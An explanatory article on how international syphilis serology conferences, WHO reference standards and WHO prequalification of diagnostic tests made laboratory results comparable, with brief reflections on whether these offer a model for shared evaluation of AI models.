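# Shared AI evaluation: lessons from international standards for diagnostic tests

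## Why did countries need shared ways to check diagnostic tests?

A diagnostic test is a procedure, usually on blood or another sample from the body, that helps to show whether a person has a disease. All such tests sometimes give wrong results, and a laboratory working alone can rarely tell how often. A country that buys tests from abroad, or relies on results from foreign laboratories, therefore needs a shared way to check them. Over the last century, countries have developed reference materials that give laboratories a common scale, independent assessment of the tests that manufacturers sell, and schemes that send identical samples to many laboratories. Governments now have a related problem with artificial intelligence (AI), since companies, institutes and state agencies test the same AI models and can get different results. It is an open question whether the medical arrangements offer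 a pattern for AI.

### The syphilis conferences

Countries learned early from syphilis testing how much laboratories could differ. The standard blood test of the 1920s was the Wassermann test, introduced in 1906. A technician mixed the patient's serum (the clear liquid left when blood clots) with an extract of animal or human tissue and with complement, a group of blood proteins that can burst red blood cells. Serum from most syphilis patients forms a fine precipitate with the extract, and the precipitate takes up the complement. The technician then added prepared red cells. If they stayed whole, the result was positive. Newer "flocculation" tests didn't need red cells because they used proportions that made the same precipitate visible to the eye.

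At first the Wassermann test gave positive results only in syphilis patients, but wider use soon produced positives in other people, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *A Brief History of Laboratory Diagnostics for Syphilis*. The abstract *Value of Wassermann Test* (1914) reports that Nicolas and Gate of Lyon got positive reactions in 30 per cent of 63 patients without syphilis. A patient's diagnosis could also depend on which laboratory tested the blood. *Reliability of Wassermann Test* (1915) reports that O. D. Phelps of Worcester sent the same blood to more than one laboratory. Four laboratories agreed on 68 of 113 samples, or 60 per cent, and two laboratories agreed on 72 of another 110.

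The League of Nations, the intergovernmental body founded after the First World War, took up the problem through its Health Organisation, a forerunner of today's World Health Organization (WHO). Its experts first met in Paris in November 1922 and asked several institutes to run the Wassermann test in their own laboratories, each by its own method, alongside the flocculation tests. The institutes reported back the next year and disagreed about which tests were usable, apparently because of technical details. This account comes from *Internationale Serumkonferenz in Kopenhagen* by R. Otto (1924), the group's Berlin member.

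Thorvald Madsen, who chaired the League's Health Committee and directed the State Serum Institute in Copenhagen, decided to bring serologists together to test the same blood samples. From 19 November to 4 December 1923, specialists from London, Warsaw, Paris, Vienna, Brussels, Berlin, Heidelberg and elsewhere worked side by side at the institute. Each group ran its own method on a common stock of serum, which the city's hospitals had helped to collect. The Wassermann test performed best, giving the most positives in patients who certainly had syphilis, with few suspected false positives. The flocculation tests could not yet replace it, but they caught some cases that it missed, and the conference advised laboratories to use both. Otto thought that joint work on the same material resolved differences faster and more surely than separate studies in separate cities.

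A second Copenhagen conference, in May and June 1928, drew 37 representatives from 19 countries. Vedder reproduces its three main resolutions in *The Application of the Serological Tests for Syphilis*. The first was that a negative result does not rule out syphilis. The second was that nobody should accept a positive result from a patient with no clear history or signs of the disease until a second specimen gives the same result. The third was that positive results from several different methods make syphilis almost certain, except in a few known conditions.

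The League then repeated the design in South America. In September 1930 serologists from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and Paraguay met in Montevideo with three visitors whose tests had done best at Copenhagen: R. L. Kahn of Michigan, R. Müller of Vienna and E. J. Wyler of London. Because the visitors ran their own methods again, the South Americans could compare their results with those of tests already tried at Copenhagen. The participants examined 966 serum samples and 200 spinal fluid samples and compared twelve methods.

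The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Seventeenth Session* (1931) gives the results. Between 45.4 and 75.6 per cent of the samples from syphilis patients reacted, depending on the method. Kahn's "Standard" flocculation test was positive for 63.9 per cent of them and for none of the controls, the samples from people without syphilis. J. E. Moreau of Montevideo carried out a modified Wassermann test, which was positive for 64.7 per cent of the syphilis samples but also for 42 controls (13.9 per cent). Without the controls, Moreau's test would have looked slightly better than Kahn's.

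In 1931, Madsen told the Health Committee that flocculation methods were, for the moment, enough to obtain the best results. This reversed the 1923 finding, but both conferences could have been right. A ranking of tests applies only to the versions compared, and Kahn's test was not among those compared in 1923.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Two standard measures of a diagnostic test are **sensitivity**, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and **specificity**, the share of people without it who test negative. At Montevideo, Moreau's version had a sensitivity of 64.7 per cent and a specificity of 86.1 per cent (100 minus 13.9). Kahn's Standard test had a sensitivity of 63.9 per cent and a specificity of 100 per cent.

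The 100 per cent figure calls for some caution. If 42 samples made up 13.9 per cent of the controls, there were about 300 in total. A test that wrongly gives a positive result for one healthy person in a hundred would still produce no false positives in 300 controls about one time in twenty.

A patient who tests positive needs a different number, the **positive predictive value**, which is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of people with a negative result who don't have it. Both depend on how common the disease is among the people tested. The table applies Moreau's figures to two imagined groups of 10,000 people. Half of the first group have syphilis, as might happen in a clinic for suspected cases. The second group represents an ordinary population, and one person in a hundred has it.

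| | Suspected cases | Ordinary population |
|---|---|---|
| People with syphilis | 5,000 | 100 |
| ...who test positive | 3,235 | 65 |
| People without syphilis | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| ...who test positive | 695 | 1,376 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 4.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 71% | 99.6% |

The test is the same in both columns, but about four in five positives are correct in the clinic, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the ordinary population. Syphilis testing shifted from the first kind of group to the second. Cayton (1966), in *Serological Tests for Syphilis*, recalled that doctors had known of false positives since 1910 but had little trouble with them while they tested only likely cases. By the 1960s, most of the people tested were pregnant women, blood donors and others with no particular reason to have the disease.

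Sensitivity also varies with the patients tested, though less. In the Lyon study, the Wassermann test was positive in 60 per cent of patients at the first sore, 90 per cent in the secondary stage and 80 per cent in the tertiary stage. These percentages are rough because the study had only 40 syphilis patients. Still, a laboratory with many secondary-stage patients would publish a higher sensitivity than one with many early cases, even if both did identical work. Having both laboratories test the same samples removes that difference.

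All of these measures assume that somebody knows who has the disease. The **reference method** is the procedure accepted as showing the true state of a patient or sample. For syphilis, it was the doctor's examination together with the patient's history, and it was not very reliable. Josef Jadassohn, the dermatologist who presided at Montevideo, told the Health Committee that the controls were most probably free of syphilis, since four of the methods had given no positives among them. This argument is partly circular, because the controls were meant to test whether the methods were right.

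Among fourteen prostitutes in whom doctors had found no syphilis, Wyler's test gave no positives, Kahn's Standard test one, Müller's test seven and Kahn's more sensitive "Presumptive" test nine. Either the sensitive tests had detected infections that the doctors had missed, or they had given false positives. Jadassohn found the differences hard to explain, and the conference had nothing beyond the doctors' diagnoses and the tests themselves to show which was right.

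Some clinicians held that an examination must confirm every positive Wassermann result. Vedder argued that even the best clinicians would miss more cases without the test than the test would miss without the clinician, provided that the laboratory examined both blood and spinal fluid. A patient who repeatedly tested positive by two methods but looked healthy would then be evidence that the examination had missed a case. If Vedder was right, a study that judges the test against the examination would count some correct positive results as errors. Vedder also admitted that repeating the test cannot distinguish syphilis from yaws, a tropical infection that produces positive reactions about as reliably.

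### Unit, product and laboratory

When two laboratories report different results for the same patient, the cause may be the unit of measurement, the test itself or the laboratories' work, and each needs a different remedy.

Trouble with units was clearest in therapeutic sera, the antibody preparations that doctors injected against diphtheria and tetanus. Laboratories made them in living animals, so their strength varied from batch to batch. Before 1914 the German scientist Paul Ehrlich dealt with this by establishing a standard preparation, a unit defined by it and a method for comparing other sera with it. His institute in Frankfurt kept the preparation and supplied it to others. *International health work* (2011) describes how the First World War cut off that supply and several countries developed their own units. *The Spectator* (1929) reported that doctors were often unsure how strong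 a serum was because the units differed from country to country.

In December 1921 Madsen got experts from both sides of the war to agree on common standards, which the Copenhagen institute would keep. By 1937 the League announced that 31 countries had officially adopted its units and standards. *International health work* allows for some propaganda in that announcement but still rates the work as immensely valuable to laboratories.

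Units matter for yes-or-no tests too, because the answer usually depends on a quantity. In a 1918 paper, W. d'Este Emery asked how strong a Wassermann reaction had to be before a doctor could diagnose syphilis. Two laboratories that set different thresholds will disagree about borderline patients even if both run the test perfectly. Emery's first requirement was an agreed unit to which everyone could relate their results. According to the summary in *The Standardization of the Wassermann Reaction* (1919), laboratories could keep their own techniques for daily use and turn to the common one when they needed to compare results. Today, laboratories use reference materials to make their results comparable. The most authoritative are WHO's International Standards, which are biological materials with an agreed value in International Units.

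Some tests are worse than others, and a common unit does not improve them. To show that one test is worse than another, a study must compare them on the same samples, with the same standard of laboratory work. WHO does this for products now on sale as part of prequalification, its assessment of diagnostic products. UN agencies and countries use the resulting list to guide their purchases.

Nearly every method at Montevideo came with its own operator, so the comparison could not fully separate the quality of a method from how well it was performed. Six other entries were modified Wassermann tests like Moreau's, and three of those gave no false positives. The fault could have been in Moreau's recipe or in the way the laboratory carried it out. An American committee had the same problem a few years later. In its first evaluation, thirteen serologists tested 14,238 blood samples and 2,860 spinal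 fluid samples under nearly ideal conditions, in the laboratories where the methods had originated. Simpson and Vonderlehr (1937) recalled the committee's warning that other laboratories using the same methods would not necessarily do as well. The second evaluation tried to come closer to ordinary conditions.

Even a good test gives bad results if a laboratory technician measures carelessly, stores the reagents badly or misreads a faint reaction. The 1923 conference had already insisted that only experienced workers in properly equipped laboratories should run any of the methods. The modern check is proficiency testing, also called external quality assessment in medicine, in which an organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers with the expected ones. Phelps's parcels of blood were a crude forerunner, since they could show that laboratories disagreed but,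 without known answers, could not show which was wrong.

### The proposed parallel with AI

The three sources of disagreement would have counterparts in AI evaluation: test items with agreed answers would correspond to reference materials, the model (the trained AI system) to the product, and the evaluator (an organisation that tests AI models) to the laboratory. Two published scores could then differ because of the items and their scoring, the models, or the way each evaluator ran the test. Governments have begun to examine the last of these by testing the same models jointly.

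In AI testing, a **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A **hidden test set** is a set of benchmark items that developers are not allowed to see. The items are hidden to prevent **contamination**, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may score well because it was trained on the answers, in which case its score overstates how well it can do new tasks.

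The parallel is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Kahn could test the same serum repeatedly without changing how his test reacted to it, whereas an AI developer who obtains the test items can train the next model on them. It is also unclear which part of AI evaluation corresponds to the diagnostic test. A syphilis test is a measuring instrument, and the conferences checked that instrument. In AI, the benchmark is arguably the instrument and the model is closer to the patient, so the benchmark's sensitivity and specificity should be checked. That would require a reference method, an accepted way of knowing what a model can do, and it is not clear that AI has one even as good as the clinical examination of 1930.

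## How do reference materials and panels make results comparable?

Paul Ehrlich's standard preparation gave laboratories a common unit for antitoxins before 1914. A century later, the first trials of COVID-19 vaccines had no common unit for the antibodies they produced. In an Oxford trial, volunteers averaged 157 units four weeks after one dose. A Chinese trial reported about 657 units at the higher of its two doses, and a Russian trial reported 14,703 after two injections. Each laboratory had its own unit, and the tests did not all use the same viral protein to catch the antibodies. Knezevic, Mattiuzzo and colleagues concluded in *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines* (2022) that nobody could tell from such figures which vaccine gave the strongest response.

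Laboratories can make their results comparable by all measuring the same reference material alongside their patients' samples and reporting each patient's result relative to it.

### The arithmetic of a shared unit

Suppose a virus standard contains 10,000 International Units (IU) per millilitre. Two laboratories each measure it alongside blood from the same patient by counting copies of the virus's genetic material.

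| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for the standard (10,000 IU) | 20,000 copies | 5,000 copies |
| Reading for the patient | 40,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
| Patient divided by standard | 2 | 2 |
| Reported result | 20,000 IU | 20,000 IU |

The two laboratories' results for the patient differ fourfold in copies but are the same in International Units. Laboratory B finds a quarter as many copies as A in everything it tests, perhaps because it loses more virus while preparing the samples. Any such loss affects the standard and the patient's blood equally, so it cancels when B divides the patient's reading by the standard's, and neither laboratory needs to know the true number of copies.

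### From proposal to replacement

WHO's second standard for the RNA of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, shows how these materials come about. RNA is the virus's genetic material, and the usual laboratory tests detect it by copying it many times. More than 400 laboratories and companies had received more than 1,800 vials of the first standard, and stocks were running out. In October 2022, WHO's Expert Committee on Biological Standardization endorsed a proposal to replace it. The committee dates from 1947 and reports to WHO's Executive Board, according to WHO's *Expert Committee on Biological Standardization*.

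*Collaborative Study for the Establishment of the Second WHO International Standard* (Bentley, Le Duff and colleagues, 2023) describes how the material was made at the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC), one of the centres that make and store WHO's standards. Staff grew an early isolate of the virus, killed it with acid and heat, and checked for three weeks that nothing in it could still infect cells. They then made a single batch of 2.8 litres, so every user gets practically the same material, and divided it into about 5,000 glass ampoules of half a millilitre each. They weighed some of the ampoules during filling to check that the volumes were even, then freeze-dried the contents and sealed the glass.

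A standard also has to last. NIBSC stored some ampoules at up to 45°C for as long as six months and used the results to estimate a loss of 0.07 per cent a year under normal storage at −20°C.

Twenty-six laboratories agreed to test the material. Three withdrew for lack of resources and one could not get an import permit in time, leaving 22 in 11 countries. They received up to ten coded samples, including the old standard, the new candidate and several later variants of the virus, without knowing which was which. Each laboratory ran its usual tests three times over a series of dilutions and sent its raw results to NIBSC. Together they used 34 methods. WHO does not usually screen the laboratories in these studies for skill. Burns (2013) said in *Assessing the Commutability of WHO International Standards*, a talk on NIBSC's work, that this is because the study should also show how a standard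 performs in less experienced laboratories.

To assign a value to the new standard, the team repeated the calculation used for laboratories A and B, with the old standard as the reference and the new one in place of the patient's sample. The old standard had a value of about 50 million IU per millilitre. Measured against it, the new standard had a value of about 60 million IU per millilitre, and the team proposed a rounded value of about 32 million IU for each half-millilitre ampoule.

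The unit is arbitrary. Knezevic and colleagues explain that antibodies cannot be measured in grams, as a pure chemical can, because blood serum contains a mixture of many different antibodies, and no single mass expresses their shared effect on the virus. WHO therefore declared that each ampoule of its first COVID-19 antibody standard contained 250 IU. Only the material itself defines the unit, so when the stock runs out, the unit can be maintained only through the comparison with the next batch. Any error in that comparison carries over to every later batch. Bentley and colleagues excluded outlying results from their calculation partly to keep the unit from drifting.

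Finally, the committee decides whether to adopt the material and its value. At its April 2026 meeting, NIBSC's projects led to 12 new or replacement standards and reagents, including a seventh-generation standard for two blood-clotting proteins, according to NIBSC's *New standards established at WHO Expert Committee on Biological Standardisation April meeting* (2026).

Making a standard usually takes two or three years, according to Burns. WHO adopted the first COVID-19 antibody standard in December 2020, about five months after the laboratory study began in July. Vaccine developers needed something sooner, so NIBSC had sent out plasma from one recovered patient as a stopgap a few months into the pandemic. It later measured the plasma against the finished standard so that more than 250 users could convert their old results into International Units. Demand for the standard was so high that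 the stock ran out by August 2021 (WHO, 2022).

### How much closer the laboratories came

In the RNA study, the methods that counted copies gave readings of the first standard that differed by a factor of 27. After the team expressed the results relative to a standard, these methods agreed to within a factor of three. Two sets of results were already in International Units, and both were within about 10 per cent of the assigned value.

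This comparison was easy because the old and new standards were almost the same material. The virus variants were a harder test. Bentley and colleagues measured the spread as the standard deviation, *s*, of the logarithms of the results. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two thirds of laboratories' results fall within a factor of 10<sup>*s*</sup> of the average. For the variants, this factor was about 2.5 to 2.7 among the quantitative methods before calibration and 1.5 to 1.8 afterwards, even with the yes-or-no tests included. The later figures exclude outliers, which may account for part of the improvement. All the variants also came from laboratory stocks, so the study could not show directly how well the standard would work for patients' swabs.

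The antibody standard had a more mixed record. Knezevic and colleagues report that 44 laboratories in 15 countries tried it with 125 methods, although WHO (2020) counts 51 laboratories. The material was pooled plasma from 11 recovered patients. Some of the methods were neutralisation tests, which measure how well a sample stops the virus from infecting cells. Their results came much closer together once the laboratories expressed them relative to the standard. Most of the others were binding tests, which measure how many antibodies attach to a chosen piece of the virus. Results from these also became more consistent, but the committee wanted more data before assigning them an International Unit.

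Its caution seems justified. *Harmonization of Determination of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* reviews several later studies of binding tests. Perkmann and colleagues found no significant gain in agreement among five methods in people who had received one dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Infantino and colleagues found better agreement on average in a mixture of patients and vaccinated people, but did not consider the tests interchangeable.

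Part of the trouble is that the tests measure different things. The quantity a measurement is meant to determine is called the **measurand**, and "antibodies to SARS-CoV-2" covers several measurands. WHO also issued a set of plasma samples with different antibody levels. NIBSC lists two of them as containing 1,473 and 210 units of neutralising antibody, a ratio of seven to one, but 713 and 295 units of antibody to the virus's N protein, a ratio of 2.4 to one. Both ratios can be correct, because a person can have many antibodies of one kind and few of the other, so no common unit will make a neutralisation test agree with a test for N antibodies.

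### The chain from the standard to the patient

A patient's result is usually connected to an International Standard indirectly, through a series of intermediate comparisons. Stocks of the standards are limited, and WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards* explains that they go mainly to national control laboratories, manufacturers and other qualified laboratories. **Traceability** means that somebody can follow the series of comparisons back from the patient's result to the agreed reference.

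The written rules are in ISO 17511, a document from the International Organization for Standardization. Theodorsson (2022), in *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020*, sets out the six kinds of chain that it allows. The most complete one suits a simple substance such as glucose:

1. A national measurement institute certifies the purity of a batch of the substance.
2. It weighs some of the batch into a solvent, which gives a solution of known strength.
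3. With that solution it calibrates a reference method, and uses the method to assign a value to something closer to a patient's sample, such as pooled human plasma.
4. A manufacturer uses the plasma to assign a value to its own working calibrator.
5. It uses the working calibrator to assign values to the calibrators that it sells with its test.
6. The hospital laboratory calibrates its instrument with those and measures the patient's blood.

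Every step adds some uncertainty, which carries through to the later steps. Because this chain begins with a weighing, another institute could rebuild it if the materials were lost. Not every chain can begin this way. Enzyme activity depends on the measurement conditions, so an internationally agreed procedure defines what is being measured and takes the place of the pure substance. For antibodies and many other biological materials, the chain begins with WHO's ampoule and its International Units.

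The Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM) keeps a public database of materials and methods fit for the upper end of traceability chains. Miller, Myers and colleagues report in *Overcoming challenges regarding reference materials and regulations that influence global standardization* that it lists certified materials for about 160 substances and reference methods for about 180 measurands. Medicine uses thousands of measurands. WHO and other providers offer a few hundred more materials but do not submit them to JCTLM's review.

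Even a good reference material doesn't make results comparable until manufacturers recalibrate their tests to it, and they often have reasons not to. Miller and colleagues give the example of C-peptide, a by-product of insulin production that doctors measure in people with diabetes. Two organisations independently developed calibration chains for it, and manufacturers were reluctant to adopt either until someone decided which to use. Recalibration can also require new approval in every country where the test is sold, even if the only change is the number by which the instrument multiplies its readings.

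### When the standard does not behave like a patient's sample

The arithmetic for laboratories A and B assumed that each test detects the standard as well as it detects virus in the patient's blood. Suppose instead that B's test detects the standard only half as well. B now reads the standard as 2,500 copies but still reads the patient's sample as 10,000. That is four times the standard's reading, so B reports 40,000 IU, while A still reports 20,000. If doctors start treatment at 30,000 IU, the patient would be treated based on B's result but not on A's.

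The error comes from a mismatch between the standard and B's test, not from B's measurement of the patient. Suppose a test registers *s* copies for each unit of the standard, and *p* copies for the same amount of virus in a patient's sample. The laboratory then reports the true value multiplied by *p*/*s*. Two laboratories agree if *p*/*s* is the same for both, however much their values of *p* differ. In the first example the ratio was 1 for both laboratories, and in the second it was 1 for A and 2 for B.

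A reference material has **commutability** if it behaves in different tests as real patient samples do. In the second example the standard lacks it. (Test items for AI would need a similar property, since they are useful only if models handle them as they handle real tasks.)

The direct check is to run the material and a set of patients' samples through the same tests. If one test reads the patients' samples 10 per cent higher than another, it should also read the material about 10 per cent higher. JCTLM's *Commutability of certified reference materials* (2018) recommends setting the largest acceptable discrepancy in advance, based on what medical decisions can tolerate. An older practice was to check only that the material fell within the scatter of the patients' results, which made the check easier to pass when the tests were erratic.

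Producers told Miller and colleagues that commutability studies can take up as much as 70 per cent of the resources for making a reference material. Burns said in 2013 that WHO's studies often could not include the 30 to 50 patient samples that a thorough check needs, because the laboratories give their time free and the samples are scarce. NIBSC once avoided this problem by including a candidate diphtheria standard in an existing European scheme for checking laboratories, which gave it results for 148 human serum samples from 16 methods without a separate study.

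Commutability also conflicts with the other requirements for a standard, which has to stay stable for 15 years or more, survive shipping in warm weather and not be infectious. Producers therefore pool, purify, inactivate and freeze-dry their materials, and any of these steps can make a material less like a fresh patient sample.

Bentley and colleagues found a clear case of this in one of their ten samples, WHO's standard for SARS-CoV-2 antigen, meaning the viral proteins that rapid tests detect. Its makers had inactivated the virus with formaldehyde, and the team found that the material could not also be given a value in RNA units. Results from the quantitative methods already differed more for this sample than for any other, typically by a factor of almost four, and expressing them relative to the RNA standard widened the differences. The RNA standard worked normally for another sample,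 which contained the same Omicron variant inactivated with acid and heat. The likely cause is that formaldehyde binds RNA to protein, which hinders copying of the RNA in some tests more than in others. The material may still be a good standard for antigen tests, because formaldehyde preserves the proteins, so commutability has to be judged separately for each use of a material.

The consequences are more serious when the affected material is the calibrator. Cytomegalovirus can cause severe illness in transplant patients, and doctors base treatment decisions partly on the amount of viral DNA in the blood. In a 2009 paper that Burns cited, Caliendo and colleagues concluded that laboratories needed a commutable calibrator to bring their measurements of this virus closer together. One possible problem is that viral DNA in patients' plasma is mostly in short fragments, while the standard contains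 whole virus. A test that copies a long stretch of DNA would then detect all of the standard but only part of the patient's viral DNA, so its result would be too low. In a 2020 paper listed in JCTLM's bibliography *Commutability*, Hayden and colleagues studied how fragmentation affects the commutability of standards for both cytomegalovirus and Epstein-Barr virus.

Burns nevertheless argued that an imperfect standard can be better than none. The example of laboratories A and B supports this, since their results were fourfold apart in copies and only twofold apart after the flawed calibration. But the formaldehyde case shows that calibration can also increase disagreement, and finding out which has happened requires a study with the right samples. A shared unit also makes any remaining difference harder to notice. A doctor who sees results in "copies" from two laboratories may suspect that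 the laboratories count differently, but has less reason to suspect this when both report in IU.

WHO's experts discussed these problems at a consultation in April 2013. They agreed that future studies should include relevant patient samples, and the Expert Committee accepted that WHO's guidance needed an update (Wood and Padilla, 2013, *Outcomes of WHO consultation on commutability*). The replacement, WHO's *Recommendations for the preparation, characterization, establishment and use* (2026), appeared 13 years later. New tests keep reaching the market after the original checks are over. For these, *Demonstrating commutability of an existing certified reference material* (Miller, Deprez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a smaller study that compares the new test with one or more that passed the original checks.

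### Panels that rank tests

A calibrating standard changes the numbers that laboratories report, while a **reference panel** is used to compare the tests themselves. The panel is a set of well-characterised positive and negative samples. Several tests must all be run on these same samples, so buyers or regulators can see which tests perform better. WHO used a panel in this way to compare malaria tests.

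The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made such a panel in 2020 for molecular tests for SARS-CoV-2. A test's limit of detection is the lowest concentration of virus it detects at least 95 per cent of the time. Developers had measured their limits with different materials and in different units, so buyers could not compare their claims. The FDA sent developers the same heat-inactivated virus and a common protocol. The developers diluted the virus until their tests no longer detected it reliably. They also tested coded samples, including some with the related MERS coronavirus, which the tests were not supposed to detect. WHO had no RNA standard when this work began, so the FDA published the limits in its own unit.

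The limits ranged from 180 units per millilitre to several hundred thousand, a more than thousandfold difference between tests sold for the same purpose.

The ranking does not give each test's sensitivity. Almost any listed product will detect a very high level of virus, so the number of cases a weaker test misses depends on how much virus the people tested carry. The developers also ran the panel in their own laboratories, and other users may get less accurate results with the same products.

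## How does WHO decide whether a diagnostic test is good enough?

The FDA's panel compared the smallest amount of virus each COVID-19 test could detect. A health ministry choosing a test also needs to know things like whether next year's kits will be as good as this year's and whether a nurse in a hot clinic can follow the instructions. Strict regulators check this before a test goes on sale, but many countries have no regulator able to do so. According to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026), 70 per cent of countries have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines, and the situation for diagnostic tests is even more worrying.

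Prequalification fills part of this gap because WHO assesses a product once and any buyer can use the result. WHO began evaluating the performance of test kits for buyers in 1988. In 2010 it expanded this work into prequalification, which also covers safety and manufacturing quality. Since 1 January 2026, performance evaluation, in which a laboratory independently tests the product, has been a separate procedure, and certain products must pass it before WHO can list them (WHO, 2025).

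### Submitting the test

A company with a new rapid HIV test, which gives a result from a drop of blood within minutes, would start by sending WHO an expression of interest. This is a form with supporting documents, and the company has two chances to complete it correctly. If WHO finds the test eligible, the company signs an agreement and receives the protocol that the laboratory will follow. WHO (2025) sets out these steps in its performance evaluation procedure for the new system.

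Laboratory results are of little use to buyers if the company later changes the test. **Design lock-down** is the point at which a manufacturer has finished checking a design and formally releases it for manufacture or for submission to regulators. After that, the manufacturer can change the design only through a documented process, which includes assessing the risks, repeating any necessary checks and, where the rules require it, notifying the regulator or obtaining approval.

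WHO also has a rule about identity. The product that goes to the laboratory must be identical to the one that the company submits for prequalification, unless WHO has accepted a change in writing. Otherwise a company could have the laboratory test a carefully made version and then sell a cheaper one. In its overview of prequalification, WHO (2025) is just as strict about paperwork. A company may have given American and European regulators different documents about the same test, for example about its intended use. WHO treats these as two "regulatory versions", and an entry on its list covers only the version named there. (An identity rule would be harder to enforce for AI models, because a developer can alter a model on its own servers while its name stays the same.)

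The company then ships kits to the laboratory free of charge. The kits must come from at least two lots, where a lot is the quantity made in one production run. The laboratory says how many kits and lots it needs, but the procedure does not require the company to pick the lots at random, so it could send its best ones. Even a random choice of two lots would give limited protection. If one lot in ten were defective, both chosen lots would be sound 81 per cent of the time.

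### Testing it

The protocols usually have a clinical part, which measures sensitivity and specificity, and an analytical part. WHO's *Performance Evaluation* explains that the analytical part covers the smallest amount the test can detect, how well repeated results agree, and differences between lots. The laboratory also judges how easy the test is to use in places with little infrastructure. Since January, only the highest-risk products have gone through both parts, and the others have gone through the analytical part alone.

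When the work is finished, the laboratory sends the data and a draft report directly to WHO and may not send them to the manufacturer. WHO gives the manufacturer 30 days to comment on the draft, then writes the final version. It decides whether the test has passed based on the acceptance criteria in the protocol, the manufacturer's claims and the intended use. WHO can also stop the evaluation early if interim results show that the test will fail.

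If a test fails, the company can resubmit it only after changing the design and getting WHO to accept the change. Because results vary by chance, a company could otherwise resubmit the same mediocre test until it passed.

### Checking the laboratory

All of this depends on the laboratory's competence, which WHO assesses in advance. WHO's *The assessment process for listing of Performance Evaluation Laboratories* (2023) describes two stages. WHO first examines documents, including the laboratory's quality manual, written procedures and proficiency testing results. It also asks whether the laboratory can obtain the samples the protocol requires.

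Auditors, normally one WHO staff member and one outsider, then visit the laboratory. The laboratory must be doing its routine testing during the visit, and the auditors can interview staff at all levels and ask for any record. They apply the principles of ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO 15189 for medical laboratories. The laboratory has a month to propose corrections, and it must deal with both major and minor faults before WHO will list it. Once listed, it reports to WHO every year, tells WHO about changes and undergoes further audits.

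Most of this concerns how the laboratory works. The proficiency testing results are the most direct evidence that its answers are right.

WHO also checks each evaluation for conflicts of interest. The scientist in charge declares any interests, and if WHO considers one potentially significant, another laboratory must do the work. However, the company pays for the evaluation and, under one of two options, picks the laboratory from WHO's list.

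### Reviewing the evidence, the factory and the label

The company can apply for prequalification as soon as WHO has accepted its expression of interest, or wait for the laboratory's results and apply within 60 days of the final report. A newcomer may submit only one product until WHO has reviewed its first dossier. The assessment has three components, which run at the same time.

In the **dossier review**, external experts appointed by WHO examine the manufacturer's own evidence, including the test's design and the studies behind it. For HIV antibody tests, Braniff (2021), in *Assessment of IVDs for Prequalification*, gave minimums of 400 samples containing HIV-1, the most common type of the virus, and 1,000 samples to measure specificity. The studies had to cover at least two geographical settings and more than one lot.

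As with the controls at Montevideo, a perfect score on this many samples would not prove that a test is perfect. A test that misses one infection in 133 would still detect all 400 positive samples about one time in twenty. A test that gives a false positive for three healthy people in a thousand would also have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 1,000 negative samples right.

During the **site inspection**, a WHO inspector and outside experts check whether the factory can keep making the product that the laboratory tested. They compare the company's practices with its own rules and with standards such as ISO 13485, which covers quality management for medical devices. They also consider whether the factory can supply the test reliably. WHO may replace the visit with a review of documents if a regulator it recognises has already inspected the site.

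In the **labelling review**, WHO reads the test's instructions, labels and any advertising that makes claims about it. WHO checks that these match the evidence and suit the people who will use the test.

The test must pass all three components as well as the performance evaluation. The company must correct critical faults before listing, but WHO may let it fix lesser ones by an agreed date afterwards. Each list entry gives the product codes, the regulatory version and the manufacturing site. WHO's *Prequalified In Vitro Diagnostics* advises UN buyers to accept kits only from the sites named in the list.

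### After listing

WHO assesses a product at one point in time, so the company needs approval before it changes a component, a manufacturing process or its quality system. Such changes are routine. WHO's *Recent highlights IVD* lists twelve tests for malaria, HIV, hepatitis C and syphilis whose public reports WHO updated in spring 2026.

The company must also collect and investigate complaints, and it reports its production, sales and complaints to WHO each year. Inspectors normally return every three to five years, or sooner if something goes wrong. When WHO publishes new technical specifications for a type of test, products already on the list have three years to meet them.

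WHO's inspectors found critical faults throughout the quality system at the Indian manufacturer Meril Diagnostics, which WHO thought might put patients at risk. WHO published a notice of concern on 19 December 2025 and removed the company's products from the list on 5 January 2026, according to its *Medical product alert N°1/2026* (2026). The alert, addressed to regulators, buyers and managers of malaria, HIV and other disease programmes, came out on 16 March, 87 days after the notice of concern. This delay matters because removing a product from the list does not retrieve the kits already in clinics.

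### What WHO publishes

WHO publishes the name and application status of every product submitted for evaluation. The outcome determines how much more a buyer can see.

| Outcome | What WHO undertakes to publish | What it may also do |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes performance evaluation | Summary of the results | Publish fuller results in a joint report on several products or in a journal |
| Test fails | Name and status only | Publish the results or a warning |
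| Company withdraws, or WHO ends the evaluation early | Name and status only | Publish the results or a warning |
| Test passes the evaluation but does not get listed | Summary of the results | Take the summary down again |
| WHO lists the test | Summaries of the assessment, the inspection and the performance evaluation | Take the performance summary down if it later delists the test |

WHO owns the data and keeps the right to publish them, so a company cannot suppress a bad result by withdrawing. But WHO does not have to publish them. In the draft of the reform, which was open for comment until 30 November 2024, WHO promised a summary of the results whatever the outcome, but in the final rules it promises one only for products that pass.

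The final rules are also stricter than the draft about how laboratories share data. Under the old system, a laboratory hired by a company sent its data to the company and WHO at the same time. The draft kept this arrangement, but the final rules ended it. The revision gave laboratories more protection from the companies, although it also reduced the information buyers receive about failures.

### Why a voluntary list has force

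Companies apply voluntarily, largely because being listed gives them access to large buyers. WHO does not license tests, since only national authorities can, and it does not guarantee that listed products are fit for any particular purpose.

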